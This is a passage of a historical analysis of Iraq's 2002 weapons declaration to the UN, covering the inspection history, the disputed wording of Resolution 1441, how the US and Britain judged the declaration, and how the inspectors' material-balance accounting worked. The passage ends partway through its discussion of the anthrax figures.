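# Iraq's 2002 weapons declaration and the mistaken judgment that it was false

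## What Iraq had to declare and why few believed it

On 7 December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a document of about 12,000 pages titled "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration". Iraq denied having any banned weapons, meaning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The United States and Britain called the declaration deceptive and invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in 1991. The denial was therefore mostly true, although parts of the account around it were incomplete or untrue. Few governments had believed it, and they had good reason to doubt it after the previous eleven years.

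### The ceasefire terms of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out in February 1991. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April by twelve votes to one with two abstentions, set the terms of the formal ceasefire. It required Iraq to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless", supervised by international inspectors, of its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles, and the factories and laboratories behind them. Iraq also had to give up any nuclear weapons work. Within fifteen days it had to declare the locations, amounts and types of all these items and agree to urgent inspection.

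The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked its nuclear programme. Iraq would first disclose its weapons, the inspectors would verify the disclosure, and the weapons would then be eliminated under the inspectors' supervision. Inspectors could also name sites that Iraq had left off its list, but the process started from the declaration, so a faulty one undermined every later step.

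The embargo on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end only once the Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed all the disarmament steps. Iraq therefore had a strong reason to say it had disarmed, whether or not it had.

### What Iraq hid, and what it destroyed

Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, covered part of its chemical weapons and missiles and omitted its nuclear and biological weapons programmes. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of military industry, told the presidential secretary that Iraq need not declare the biological programme and that he would order the scientists to hide the evidence in their homes. Special Republican Guard units hid uranium-enrichment equipment, missiles and technical documents. In the first months inspectors often gave a day's notice of their destination, which left time to truck material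 out and bring it back later. In August 1991 UN Security Council Resolution 707 demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure". Iraq used that phrase as the title of its later declarations and submitted several versions of each over the years.

In July 1991, when inspections proved more thorough than he had expected, Saddam ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. This eliminated most of what the inspectors were looking for, but it broke the ceasefire terms, which required supervision, and Iraq did not document it properly. Because no inspectors had watched, there was no count that both sides accepted, only fragments in pits and Iraq's own account. Iraq told UNSCOM about the destruction only in March 1992. Amir al-Saadi, a presidential adviser, later compared the harm the secret destruction did to Iraq with that of invading Kuwait.

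Iraq also used the destruction to hide other activities. The clearest case is in UNSCOM's report of October 1995, which is annexed to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Iraq had declared that it destroyed 89 Scud-type missiles in the summer of 1991, but it had destroyed only 83. It added the other six to hide that it had been testing missiles and building its own engines. Anyone who discovered this had reason to doubt that Iraq had destroyed the 83 either.

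### The biological admission of 1995

The United Nations' *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) describes the biological weapons programme as the most covert of Iraq's unconventional weapons efforts. In its declarations of May 1992 and March 1995, Iraq admitted only to a small defensive research project that employed ten people between 1985 and the autumn of 1990.

UNSCOM discredited Iraq's story by comparing quantities. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), inspectors reviewed all their information in the autumn of 1994 and tried to draw up a material balance for equipment and for growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. A material balance compares what a country made or imported with what it used, destroyed or still has. Iraq could not explain where its media had gone. The review strengthened the suspicion that a plant called Al Hakam made biological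 warfare agents, and interviews with more than fifty Iraqis followed.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, "in the light of irrefutable evidence", according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. It still denied ever putting the agents into weapons, and repeated the denial in a new "full, final and complete" declaration on 4 August. A few days later Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan. On 17 August Iraqi officials told UNSCOM to disregard the 4 August declaration and said that Iraq had filled 166 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads with botulinum toxin, anthrax and aflatoxin, and had deployed them in January 1991.

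The dates show that the inspectors' own work forced Iraq's first admission before the defection forced the second, though popular accounts often credit the defection with exposing the programme. The episode taught UNSCOM that a gap in a material balance could point to a real weapons programme, as it did in 1995.

As part of the confession, Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, falsely said that Kamel had hidden all this without the leadership's knowledge. On 20 August an Iraqi general directed the departing UNSCOM chairman to Kamel's farm, where a locked chicken house held boxes with well over half a million pages of weapons documents. Iraq had maintained for years that it had destroyed all such papers. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Guard officers had moved them between safe houses, burned about a quarter, and driven the rest to the farm by night to put the blame on Kamel. Inspectors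 noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as though someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look long undisturbed.

The papers contradicted other declarations. Iraq had described its work on VX, a nerve agent, as laboratory-scale and limited to 1987 and 1988. UNSCOM now concluded that the work had run from at least May 1985 to December 1990 and had reached industrial scale.

### Two ways to be wrong

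UNSCOM had reason to be embarrassed. In June 1995 it had reported that it understood Iraq's missile and chemical programmes well and that their essential capabilities were gone. According to a summary headed *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, the remaining uncertainties did not fit a pattern of concealment. Four months later UNSCOM withdrew its assurances and wrote that it could not rule out hidden stocks of VX.

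A customs officer who has caught a traveller smuggling three times has good reason to doubt him when he says his suitcase is empty, but she can't tell from his record what is in it today. She makes a false accusation if she judges a true declaration false and fines him, and a false clearance if she accepts a false declaration and lets him through with a suitcase full of whisky. As long as the suitcase stays shut, she can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other.

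In June 1995 UNSCOM wrongly cleared Iraq by accepting declarations that hid the scale of its weapons programmes, the tests and the documents, though most of the weapons had gone by then, judging by what the Iraq Survey Group found. In its last big report, reproduced in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), UNSCOM admitted that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, and said it had reached its favourable conclusions by taking declarations at face value. After 1995 it asked for physical remains or documents as evidence.

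It was reasonable to give no weight to Iraq's denial that it had weapons. By UNSCOM's account of the missile talks, Iraq mostly disclosed new facts only when it could see that the inspectors already had them from other sources. A government that behaves this way will deny having weapons whether or not it has them, so its denial is little evidence either way. Treating the denial as a sign that the weapons existed required other evidence.

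In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse the burden of proof by demanding that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had prohibited items or certify that it had disarmed. UNSCOM refused, arguing that Iraq controlled the most important information and that reversing the burden would invite serious error. This is a strong argument if the aim is to avoid clearing a state that still has weapons, but a state that has truly destroyed both its weapons and the paperwork can never meet the demand for proof. UNSCOM replied that the paperwork existed. Iraq had often claimed that documents were lost, and then inspectors had found them or Iraq had produced them.

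### Four years without inspectors

Iraq cut back its cooperation with UN inspectors in August 1998 and ended it on 31 October. The inspectors left in December, immediately before American and British forces bombed Iraq in Operation Desert Fox, and Iraq did not let the inspectors return. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. UNMOVIC had no access to Iraq for its first three years. Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, according to its *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003).

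For almost four years, nobody added to the inspectors' record. UNSCOM's report of January 1999 remained the fullest public account, and it listed weapons and agents that were "unaccounted for". This meant that Iraq's records did not prove what had happened to them, not that anyone had shown they existed. UNSCOM wrote only that inspectors were unable to verify Iraq's claim to have no proscribed weapons left.

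### Resolution 1441 and its "and"

On 8 November 2002 all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 1441, which the United States and Britain had sponsored. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) gives the full text and summarizes the debate. In paragraph 1 the Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations. In law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to release the other parties from their side of an agreement, in this case the 1991 ceasefire. In paragraph 2 the Council nevertheless gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply".

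Paragraph 3 of Security Council Resolution 1441 gave Iraq 30 days to supply a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. The declaration also had to cover delivery systems such as drones, any weapons Iraq held and their precise locations, and chemical, biological and nuclear work that Iraq called civilian. Inspectors were to resume work within 45 days, with access to any site, including the presidential palaces. Iraq accepted the resolution on 13 November and delivered the declaration one day before the deadline.

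Paragraph 4 set out what would follow from a bad declaration. It used the word "and" to join two conditions. The first was "false statements or omissions" in the declarations that Iraq made under the resolution, and the second was any failure by Iraq to obey the resolution and "cooperate fully" in carrying it out. The text called these "a further material breach" and referred the matter to the Council, which would assess it under paragraphs 11 and 12.

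The dispute is over the "and" in the middle. On the strict reading, a further breach required both a false or incomplete declaration and a failure to comply and cooperate. On the broad reading, either was enough, just as a notice saying "smoking and eating are forbidden" forbids each separately. The UN's own press summary used the broad reading, under which *any* false statement or omission would count. Both readings are grammatical. The singular "a further material breach" slightly supports the strict reading, as does the fact that a document covering decades of work was almost certain to omit something.

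Supporters of the broad reading had a cleverer argument. Paragraph 3 required an accurate and complete declaration, so a false one was already a failure to comply with the resolution and would meet both halves of the test. But this argument makes the opening words of paragraph 4 redundant. The sponsors did not settle the matter afterwards. A draft follow-up resolution that CBS News published repeated the same construction, including the "and".

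A smaller change of wording affected who would judge whether Iraq had complied. The closing reference is to "paragraph 11 or 12" in a late draft on Al-Bab, a website about the Arab world, and to "11 and 12" in the adopted text. Paragraph 11 told Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, to report any Iraqi failure to comply, and paragraph 12 committed the Council to meet at once on such a report. Russia and China said that only the two inspection bodies could report a violation. John Negroponte, the American ambassador, said that a member state could do so too. He assured the Council that the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" on the use of force, but added that nothing in it would stop a state from acting on its own if the Council failed to act.

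On either reading of the "and", the test covered omissions as well as falsehoods. Iraq could truthfully say it had no weapons and still fail by leaving out a foreign supplier or an old missile test. So a finding that the declaration broke paragraph 4 would not have shown that Iraq was armed.

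## What the declaration said and how it was judged in December 2002

### The document

Iraqi officials gave the inspectors a stack of documents and CD-ROMs at the Canal Hotel in Baghdad at 8 p.m. on 7 December 2002, according to a joint press statement by UNMOVIC and the IAEA (2002). Burns and Sanger (2002) reported in the New York Times article *Iraq Says Report to the U.N. Shows No Banned Arms* that Major General Hussam Muhammad Amin, who was in charge of preparing the declaration, lifted a grey fibreglass suitcase onto a table and checked off each sheaf of paper with a UN official. The Iraqis then tied the suitcase with string and sealed it with red wax for the journey to New York. The IAEA received its own copy in Vienna the next day.

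Counts of the length differ a little. The figure of 11,807 pages comes from *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002), by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which gives ministers the agreed view of the intelligence agencies. *Iraq Report* (2002), a bulletin of the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), carried Amin's breakdown of about 6,300 pages on missiles, 2,400 on the nuclear programme, 1,800 on chemical weapons and 1,330 on biological weapons. These round figures add up to 11,830. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, said 12,200 at a press conference on 19 December, which his department published as *Powell Says Iraq Remains "In Material Breach" Of U.N. Obligations* (2002). He may have included a 350-page report on the inspectors' monitoring equipment that Amin also mentioned, which would bring Amin's total to 12,180. UNMOVIC's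 *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) gives "more than 12,000", including supporting documents.

The declaration was in English, Arabic and Russian. At least 4,000 pages were in Arabic, according to Outlook India's *The Iraqi Declaration*, including much of the newest material. In the nuclear part, for instance, six volumes on the years before 1991 were mostly in English, while the single volume on 1991 to 2002 was largely in Arabic.

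Amin summed up the contents for reporters: "we declare that Iraq is empty of any weapons of mass destruction". Iraq maintained in the declaration that it had no such weapons when the inspectors left at the end of 1998, and that it had not designed, bought, made or stored any since. It wrote that it had in practice abandoned all work on nuclear weapons in April 1991.

### What was old and what was new

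Most of the weapons material was old. Blix (2002), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, traced the biological part to a declaration of September 1997, and the chemical and missile parts to declarations of 1996 with later updates. The nuclear part matched Iraq's declaration of April 1998, according to the IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*. British analysts noticed that the biological section still had the typing errors of 1997. Iraq had removed the names of its scientists but offered to supply them on request. Powell said Iraq had copied long passages from UN and IAEA reports and removed their criticism of Iraq. Negroponte, the American ambassador, called the text "padded with reams of extraneous material", according to *Iraq Declaration 'Totally Fails' to Meet U.N. Requirements* from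 DVIDS, the US military's news service.

That the declaration repeated earlier accounts is weak evidence that Iraq was lying, because if its last account of what it did in 1991 had been true, it would have given the same one in 2002. But the inspectors had already found those accounts incomplete, and Iraq added hardly any documents to support them. This was a failure, because the Security Council had asked for a complete declaration as a final opportunity.

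The declaration contained some new information. Iraq expanded its material balance for precursors, the chemicals it had used to make chemical agents. It listed 40 additional sites with biological activity, though the British thought the list superficial. It declared new missile projects, two new drones and an abandoned attempt to adapt an anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. It also admitted repairing equipment it had destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision and using it to make chlorine at a civilian plant.

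The new missile information was damaging to Iraq. Iraq was building the Al Samoud missile with parts from an imported anti-aircraft missile, although UNSCOM had told it in 1994 and again in 1997 not to use them this way. In a separate monitoring report, Iraq disclosed that the Al Samoud had flown beyond the permitted 150 kilometres in 13 tests, once reaching 183. UNMOVIC ruled in February 2003 that the Al Samoud 2 version was a prohibited weapon. Iraq had supplied the evidence that it was breaking the missile limit while denying that it had any weapons of mass destruction. British intelligence had reported in early November that Iraq might admit a small part of its illegal activity, so a suspicious reader could take even this apparent candour as a tactic.

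Iraq also gave UNMOVIC an Air Force document on its use of chemical bombs in the war with Iran. An UNSCOM inspector had found it in 1998, but Iraqi officials had taken it away. British defence analysts wrote on 16 December that Iraq had failed to provide it. Two days later the JIC added that UNMOVIC might by now have it, and on 19 December Blix confirmed that his staff were studying it.

### Who could read it

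On Friday 6 December, all fifteen members of the Security Council agreed to wait for the text until UN experts had screened it for information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Preston (2002) reported in the New York Times that the United States got this decision reversed over the weekend. Powell and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, did not want to wait the seven to ten days that screening would take. Powell telephoned officials in Colombia, which held the Council's rotating presidency. On a visit there earlier that week, he had announced a large increase in American military aid. Colombia's ambassador then asked Blix to give the Americans a copy. A Colombian diplomat called this a "political decision".

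American officials copied the declaration for the other four permanent members. Britain and France got their copies on Monday and Russia and China on Tuesday, according to the news agency IPS. The Americans argued that all five permanent members already had nuclear weapons and would learn nothing dangerous. The worry about publication was reasonable, and Iraq shared it. Its foreign minister, Naji Sabri, had warned the Council that publishing the sections on research and production techniques was risky. His ministry nevertheless accused Washington of seeking to tamper with the documents. Blix and Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, both said they had no problem with the new arrangement.

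UNMOVIC and the IAEA then prepared edited copies, as UN News' *Edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration prepared for all Security Council members* (2002) reported on 17 December. The IAEA cut details of weapons technology and of the equipment for making fissile material (the explosive core of a nuclear weapon), along with anything that would serve as a shopping list. The Council's ten elected members received about 3,500 of the 12,000 pages, according to Dawn's *Syria protests edited copy of Iraq document* (2002). Norway's foreign minister objected to Norway being treated as a "second-class country", as MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* recorded. Syria sent its copy back and asked for the full version.

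As a result, everyone judged the declaration in a hurry. Blix told the Council on 19 December that his comments were provisional because his analysts had spent their time preparing the edited version. He added that some members had had that version for only a day. Syria, the only Arab state on the Council, did not have the full text, which included thousands of pages in Arabic, in time for the debate.

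### What the inspectors concluded

Blix told the Council that some governments claimed to have convincing evidence against Iraq's denial. He said UNMOVIC was "neither in a position to confirm Iraq's statements, nor in possession of evidence" to disprove them.

Blix reasoned that a declaration cannot create confidence by itself. Iraq could list sites, give production figures and admit inspectors, and a reader would still not know whether anything remained hidden. Inspectors could check its statements only against documents, testimony from people who took part, or physical remains such as destroyed warheads. Iraq had supplied little of this evidence, so the questions that UNSCOM had left open in 1999 were still open. Among them, Blix listed the fate of 550 mustard gas shells that Iraq said it had lost, 50 conventional warheads that it said it had destroyed, and some home-made missile engines.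 He also listed the extent of its work on VX, the secret destruction of its biological agents, and its account of the growth media.

Blix separated claims that lacked support from claims that the evidence contradicted. Most of the open issues involved claims that lacked support. In "a few cases" UNMOVIC had information that appeared to contradict Iraq's account. He named one, anthrax, where there were indications that Iraq's account of its production and destruction between 1988 and 1991 "may not be accurate". Iraq had also left out of the declaration a table of imported growth media that it had given to a UN panel in February 1999, and Blix wanted to know why.

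Evidence that contradicts a claim gives a new reason to think Iraq was lying, while a lack of supporting evidence does not. But the contradiction over anthrax concerned events before the end of 1991. If Iraq had lied about how much it made or destroyed, it might still have had anthrax in 2002, but showing that it did would have required evidence that some had survived.

The IAEA was more comfortable with the declaration. Its analysts found no substantive change in the nuclear part from Iraq's 1998 declaration. They also found it consistent with their own picture of the programme before 1991 and with what their inspectors had seen between 1991 and 1998. The "key outstanding issue" was whether Iraq was telling the truth about the years since 1998. The IAEA also noted that Iraq had added no documents on weapons design or centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), and that its account of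 nuclear work after 1991 left out its attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which it seemed to have covered under missiles instead. After 68 inspections, IAEA staff had found no evidence of prohibited activity, though they were still waiting for the results of environmental samples.

The nuclear section was judged most favourably because the IAEA had the most information to check it against. Its inspectors had spent years building their own account of the programme, so they could compare Iraq's text with it. UNMOVIC had inherited a list of unanswered questions, and Iraq could not settle any of them by repeating its earlier accounts.

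### The British yardstick

The JIC discussed and approved its assessment on 18 December. An annex contained a 16 December analysis by the Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS), the Ministry of Defence's intelligence analysts, who judged the declaration "neither current, accurate, nor complete".

The DIS had read the English text and translated what looked like the key sections of the Arabic. It had not seen the backlog of six-monthly monitoring reports, covering 1998 to 2002, that Iraq had given UNMOVIC in November. Iraq said those reports included missile test results and details of its new drones. The British therefore called the declaration out of date without seeing some of Iraq's most recent information.

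The untranslated Arabic text worried the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) less than the Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS). The DIS wrote that significant information on the new missile designs had come from the Arabic text, and that more might turn up there. *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, part of the report of the later British public inquiry into the war, quotes minutes in which the JIC called the declaration "surprisingly bad" and thought the remaining Arabic "unlikely to contain the missing information".

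The British compared what they had read with Iraq's earlier declarations, their own intelligence databases, and the dossier on Iraq's weapons that their government had published in September 2002. The beliefs or data against which a declaration is checked determine in advance what it can prove.

Comparing the declaration with Iraq's earlier ones was a sound way to check whether Iraq had changed its story or answered UNSCOM's questions. The British correctly found that Iraq had mostly done neither.

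Comparing the declaration with the British dossier could not show whether Iraq was armed. The dossier claimed that Iraq had usable chemical and biological weapons, had recently made more agents, was still working on nuclear weapons, and had up to 20 missiles with a range of 650 kilometres. Iraq would have denied these claims whether it was armed or not, so the British would have called the declaration false in either case. Only a confession could have agreed with the dossier, and a disarmed Iraq could have confessed only by lying.

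Checking a declaration against intelligence works when the intelligence is well founded and the analysts are willing to let the declaration count against it. Some of the British comparisons were useful because inspectors could follow them up. For example, Iraq declared eight L-29 training jets for conversion into drones, and only four test flights between 1997 and 2000, two of which ended in crashes. The Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS) believed that seven aircraft still worked, which inspectors could check by counting them, and that Iraq had left out two important tests in 1998. But on the main question, whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, the DIS did not propose anything that could have changed its mind. It wrote that it "continue[d] to judge" that Iraq had an offensive chemical weapons programme, kept seed stocks of biological agents and could produce them on an industrial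 scale.

Intelligence about the declaration itself also contributed to the mistaken judgment. By late November the British had reports that Iraq would omit references to its banned weapons and try to swamp UNMOVIC with paper. The declaration that arrived was long and listed no banned weapons, which fitted the prediction, but a disarmed Iraq anxious to seem thorough would also have sent a long declaration that listed none.

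The nuclear section got the fairest treatment. The DIS called Iraq's description of its programme before 1991 "largely accurate", because other intelligence corroborated it. The JIC judged the section accurate as far as it went but incomplete, because Iraq had not addressed claims in the dossier such as the one that it had sought uranium in Africa.

The JIC also made it a key judgement that Iraq had made "no attempt" to deal with the points in the dossier. The Iraq Inquiry objected that this "made the dossier a test for Iraq", when it was up to the UN, not Britain, to set the test. Resolution 1441 required Iraq to declare its programmes, not to answer a British publication. Iraq had already published a rebuttal, and the JIC conceded that the Iraqis might feel this was enough.

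In the United States, a CIA-led review compared the declaration with reports from spies and defectors, satellite images, intercepted messages and UN records, according to The Vindicator's *Declaration includes nuke secrets of past*. The review started from the CIA's judgment, published that October in *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". While the review was under way, a State Department spokesman, Richard Boucher, said that the United States knew Iraq still had them. An intelligence official said there was not a single "gotcha" among Iraq's purchases abroad, but that it would take an extraordinary set of coincidences for Iraq not to be doing something illegal.

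### Powell and the eight omissions

Powell gave the American judgment on 19 December, a few hours after Blix had briefed the Council. He called the declaration a "catalogue of recycled information and flagrant omissions" and said that the omissions amounted to "another material breach". He said that Iraq had, "most brazenly of all", denied having any prohibited weapons programmes.

He then said Iraq had to prove to the world whether it had weapons of mass destruction, and added, "We are convinced they do until they prove to us otherwise."

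Blix, like Powell, expected Iraq to provide the evidence, but they differed over what to conclude if it did not. Blix would leave the question open and inspectors would keep looking, while Powell took Iraq to be armed until it proved otherwise. Powell's rule was less circular than comparing the declaration with the British dossier, because a disarmed Iraq with good records could have satisfied it. National security officials had told Burns and Sanger that the declaration must lead inspectors either to hidden weapons or to "irrefutable evidence" of their destruction. But after the undocumented destruction of 1991, Iraq could offer neither.

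Powell also restated the inspectors' findings in stronger terms. Blix had said that in a few cases some information "would appear to contradict" Iraq, but Powell reported that the inspectors had information that "directly contradicts" it. He said that UN inspectors had concluded that Iraq could have produced 26,000 litres of anthrax, then complained that Iraq was silent on "this stockpile", treating an estimate of what Iraq could have made as something it possessed.

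The same day, the U.S. State Department issued *Illustrative Examples of Omissions From the Iraqi Declaration* (2002), a fact sheet with eight headings.

| Heading | The charge | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax and other undeclared biological agents | Iraq ignored agents that it could have grown from at least 2,160 kg of growth media, including 26,000 litres of anthrax, three times what it had declared | UNSCOM's findings |
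| Ballistic missiles | Iraq made fuels suited only to a class of missile that it did not admit having, and its claim that a wider missile stayed within 150 km was not credible | Iraq's own disclosure of the fuels |
| Nuclear weapons | Iraq left out efforts to obtain uranium from Niger | None |
| VX | Iraq gave nothing to settle the doubts that experts had raised in 1999 | UNSCOM and international experts |
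| Chemical and biological weapons munitions | Iraq had no credible evidence for the loss or destruction of 550 mustard shells and 400 bombs that could carry biological agents, and had not accounted for hundreds or thousands of tons of precursors | UNSCOM's report of January 1999, for the shells and bombs |
| Empty chemical munitions | Iraq had not adequately accounted for nearly 30,000 munitions that it could fill with chemical agents | None |
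| Unmanned aerial vehicles | Iraq denied any link between its drones and the spraying of chemical or biological agents | Iraq's admission in 1995 about a converted MiG-21 fighter |
| Mobile biological weapon agent facilities | Iraq gave no information on them and mentioned only refrigeration vehicles and food-testing laboratories | None |

The list mixed questions that UN inspectors had recorded with allegations by the US government, and gave both the same standing. Blix agreed that Iraq had failed to answer the questions about anthrax, VX and the mustard shells. But the declaration could have omitted uranium deals with Niger and mobile facilities only if they were real. Several headings ended with a question that assumed they were, such as what Iraq was trying to hide about its mobile biological weapon facilities. The department concluded that none of the gaps were accidents or editing mistakes.

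The "and" in paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441 also led to a dispute over whether omissions alone put Iraq in "material breach". Powell relied on the omissions alone. Jack Straw, the British Foreign Secretary, had said the day before that Iraq's text had "obvious omissions" but that Iraq would also have to obstruct the inspectors to be in material breach, according to PBS NewsHour's *Chief Inspector Says Gaps Remain in Iraq Weapons Report* (2002). The resolution's two sponsors therefore differed, at least in public and on that day. Powell did not announce any immediate consequence of the breach. He called for further study of the text, interviews with Iraqi scientists outside the country, more intensive inspections and consultation with other governments. When a reporter asked whether declaring a breach without acting on it devalued the phrase, he replied that it made clear that Iraq had not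 changed.

### Iraq's reply and the rest of the Council

Amir al-Saadi, the presidential adviser who had signed the letter sending the nuclear volumes to Vienna, answered at a press conference in Baghdad. RFE/RL's *Iraq Report* (2002) of 23 December quotes him as saying that nobody should expect anything new about the past programmes. He said the new part was in Arabic and, as far as he knew, the technical translation was unfinished. According to PBS NewsHour, he also said that the Americans and British were the ones who were worried, "because there is nothing they can pin on us".

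He was right about the translation. The DIS expected the UN's version only on 24 December and understood that the Americans did not plan to translate all of it themselves. But the new Arabic material was largely about Iraq's activities after 1991, so even a perfect translation would not have shown what had happened to the weapons Iraq made before then. Iraqi officials said they had no more information to give about those weapons, according to MEED's *Iraq delivers weapons declaration*. Blix had told them in Baghdad in November that making mustard gas was "not like marmalade" and that they must have kept some records. Two months into the new inspections, Iraq still insisted in a letter to the Secretary-General, carried by the UN information service ReliefWeb, that its account of destroying its biological weapons was "not a mere allegation".

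UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002) summarized what was said to reporters after the Council meeting, where nobody claimed that the declaration had settled the matter. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, had "no doubt" that there were omissions, and wanted hard questioning and robust inspections. Jean-Marc de La Sablière of France found few new elements in the text and said that it did not lift the doubts about what Iraq had done since 1998. He saw this as a reason to continue inspections, since their purpose was to remove such doubts. France agreed with the United States on nearly all of the document's faults but drew a different conclusion from them.

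Sergey Lavrov of Russia thought that the Council should judge the text collectively, on the basis of reports from UNMOVIC and the IAEA, and that individual members should not judge it themselves. He said that there were many allegations that Iraq was still developing weapons of mass destruction, but that no one had provided evidence. Mikhail Wehbe of Syria attended the closed meeting without taking part. He praised Iraq for cooperating and for submitting the declaration on time, and said that he could not assess a document that he had not received in full.

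The Council agreed to meet again in early January, once members had finished their own analysis. Blix briefed it on 9 January. UNMOVIC's quarterly report of 28 February, after more than 550 inspections, repeated the assessment of the declaration from Blix's first briefing.

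## Weapons "unaccounted for": the evidence from the inspectors' records

Most of the omissions that governments complained of in December 2002 could be traced to the inspectors' own reports. UNSCOM had sent the Security Council a long final report in January 1999, and that March a UN panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim listed the questions still open. UNMOVIC started from both reports in preparing its working paper of 6 March 2003, which sorted about 100 open issues into 29 groups. For each group, the paper gave Iraq's account, UNMOVIC's assessment and the steps Iraq could take to settle the matter.

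### How a material balance works

UNSCOM explained its method in the January report, which two ambassadors sent to the Council (Türk and van Walsum, 1999, *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*). Inspectors subtract the uses and losses they can confirm from Iraq's production and imports, and the remainder is "unaccounted for".

The best case was the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported.

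| What happened to the missiles | Number | How UNSCOM checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 | Iraqi documents, partly confirmed by other sources |
| Fired in tests and experiments, 1985 to 1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents, partly confirmed by other sources |
| Fired in the Gulf War | 93 | Iraqi documents, nearly all confirmed by other sources |
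| Destroyed in July 1991 in front of inspectors | 48 | Inspectors watched |
| Destroyed secretly in July and October 1991 | 85 | Remains of 83 engines |

Two missiles remained unaccounted for. The method worked here because the foreign supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery figures and the engines' serial numbers, so UNSCOM did not have to trust Iraq for the total and could dig up engines to check the losses. However, an Iraqi inventory of destroyed missiles included seven more that Iraq had built itself, and inspectors found no remains of those. The British dossier of September 2002, as the JIC summarized it, put Iraq's holdings at up to 20 such missiles. That is more than the nine missiles in the two gaps, so the figure must have been based on something other than the inspectors' balance.

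For most other items the starting total came from Iraq, and UNSCOM warned that many of its figures depended on Iraq's declared totals being right. For biological weapons it refused to draw up a balance, because there was "no firm basis for either side". Yet the best-known figure in the affair was for anthrax, a biological weapon.

The arithmetic shows why a remainder is not a stock:

*Weapons still held = remainder − items disposed of without proof + items never declared*

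Suppose Iraq made 1,000 bombs and inspectors can confirm the fate of 900, leaving 100 unaccounted for. If Iraq blew up those 100 in the desert and kept no list, it has none left. If it also built 50 more in secret and hid them, it has 50, but the number unaccounted for is still 100. For the same reason, a count of zero would not have proved that Iraq had no hidden bombs.

### Where remainders come from

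Secret destruction did more than anything else to make Iraq's accounts hard to verify. The Iraq Survey Group later wrote that it "greatly complicated" the inspectors' work. For example, Iraq said that it had melted down 77 tonnes of missile engine parts and tooling, and it presented 91 metal ingots weighing 89 tonnes. Only 24 of the ingots showed traces of engine parts, and the same foundries had been melting other material at the time. Iraq also said that local people had carried off another six tonnes of wreckage from a demolition site, which may have been true but which nobody could check.

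War also made weapons and equipment harder to account for. Armies fire munitions without keeping perfect records, and the 1991 bombing buried chemical equipment under collapsed buildings. Iraq said it had destroyed most of its paperwork.

Other unaccounted-for amounts come from chemicals that degraded. Nerve agent stays in the production figures after it has become useless. UNMOVIC noted that Iraq's sarin fell below 40 per cent purity, the minimum Iraq accepted for filling weapons, within three to twelve months. Iraq also blamed poor storage for the loss of phosphorus trichloride, an ingredient of mustard gas and VX.

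When inspectors lacked production records, they estimated output from Iraq's equipment and ingredients. This gave the most that Iraq could have made, so if a factory stood idle for half the year, what it could have made in that time would be counted as unaccounted for, even though it never existed.

Some of the figures were wrong. UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of more thionyl chloride, another ingredient, than Iraq had declared available, which left a negative remainder. The records must have been wrong by at least that amount, and errors of this kind can just as easily produce a positive remainder.

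Finally, Iraq had hidden things from the inspectors. The missing growth media of 1994 had pointed to a real weapons programme. Iraq also first claimed to have lost several mobile missile launchers in the war with Iran, then said in March 1992 that it had destroyed them in the summer of 1991. When UNSCOM showed in 1997 that this was wrong, Iraq said that it had destroyed five in October 1991, six months after the ceasefire terms had banned them. After this, inspectors could not dismiss an unexplained remainder as bad bookkeeping, but they could not tell from its size whether it reflected bad records or concealment.

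### From growth medium to anthrax

Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres of anthrax, 20 in 1989 and 8,425 in 1990. The JIC rounded this to 8,500. An annual report from the Al Hakam plant, which UNSCOM thought credible, supported the figure for 1990. But UNSCOM could not trace at least 2,160 kilograms of growth medium, and the U.S. State Department wrote that this was enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax. To conclude from the missing medium that Iraq had 26,000 litres of usable anthrax in 2002, one has to assume all of the following.

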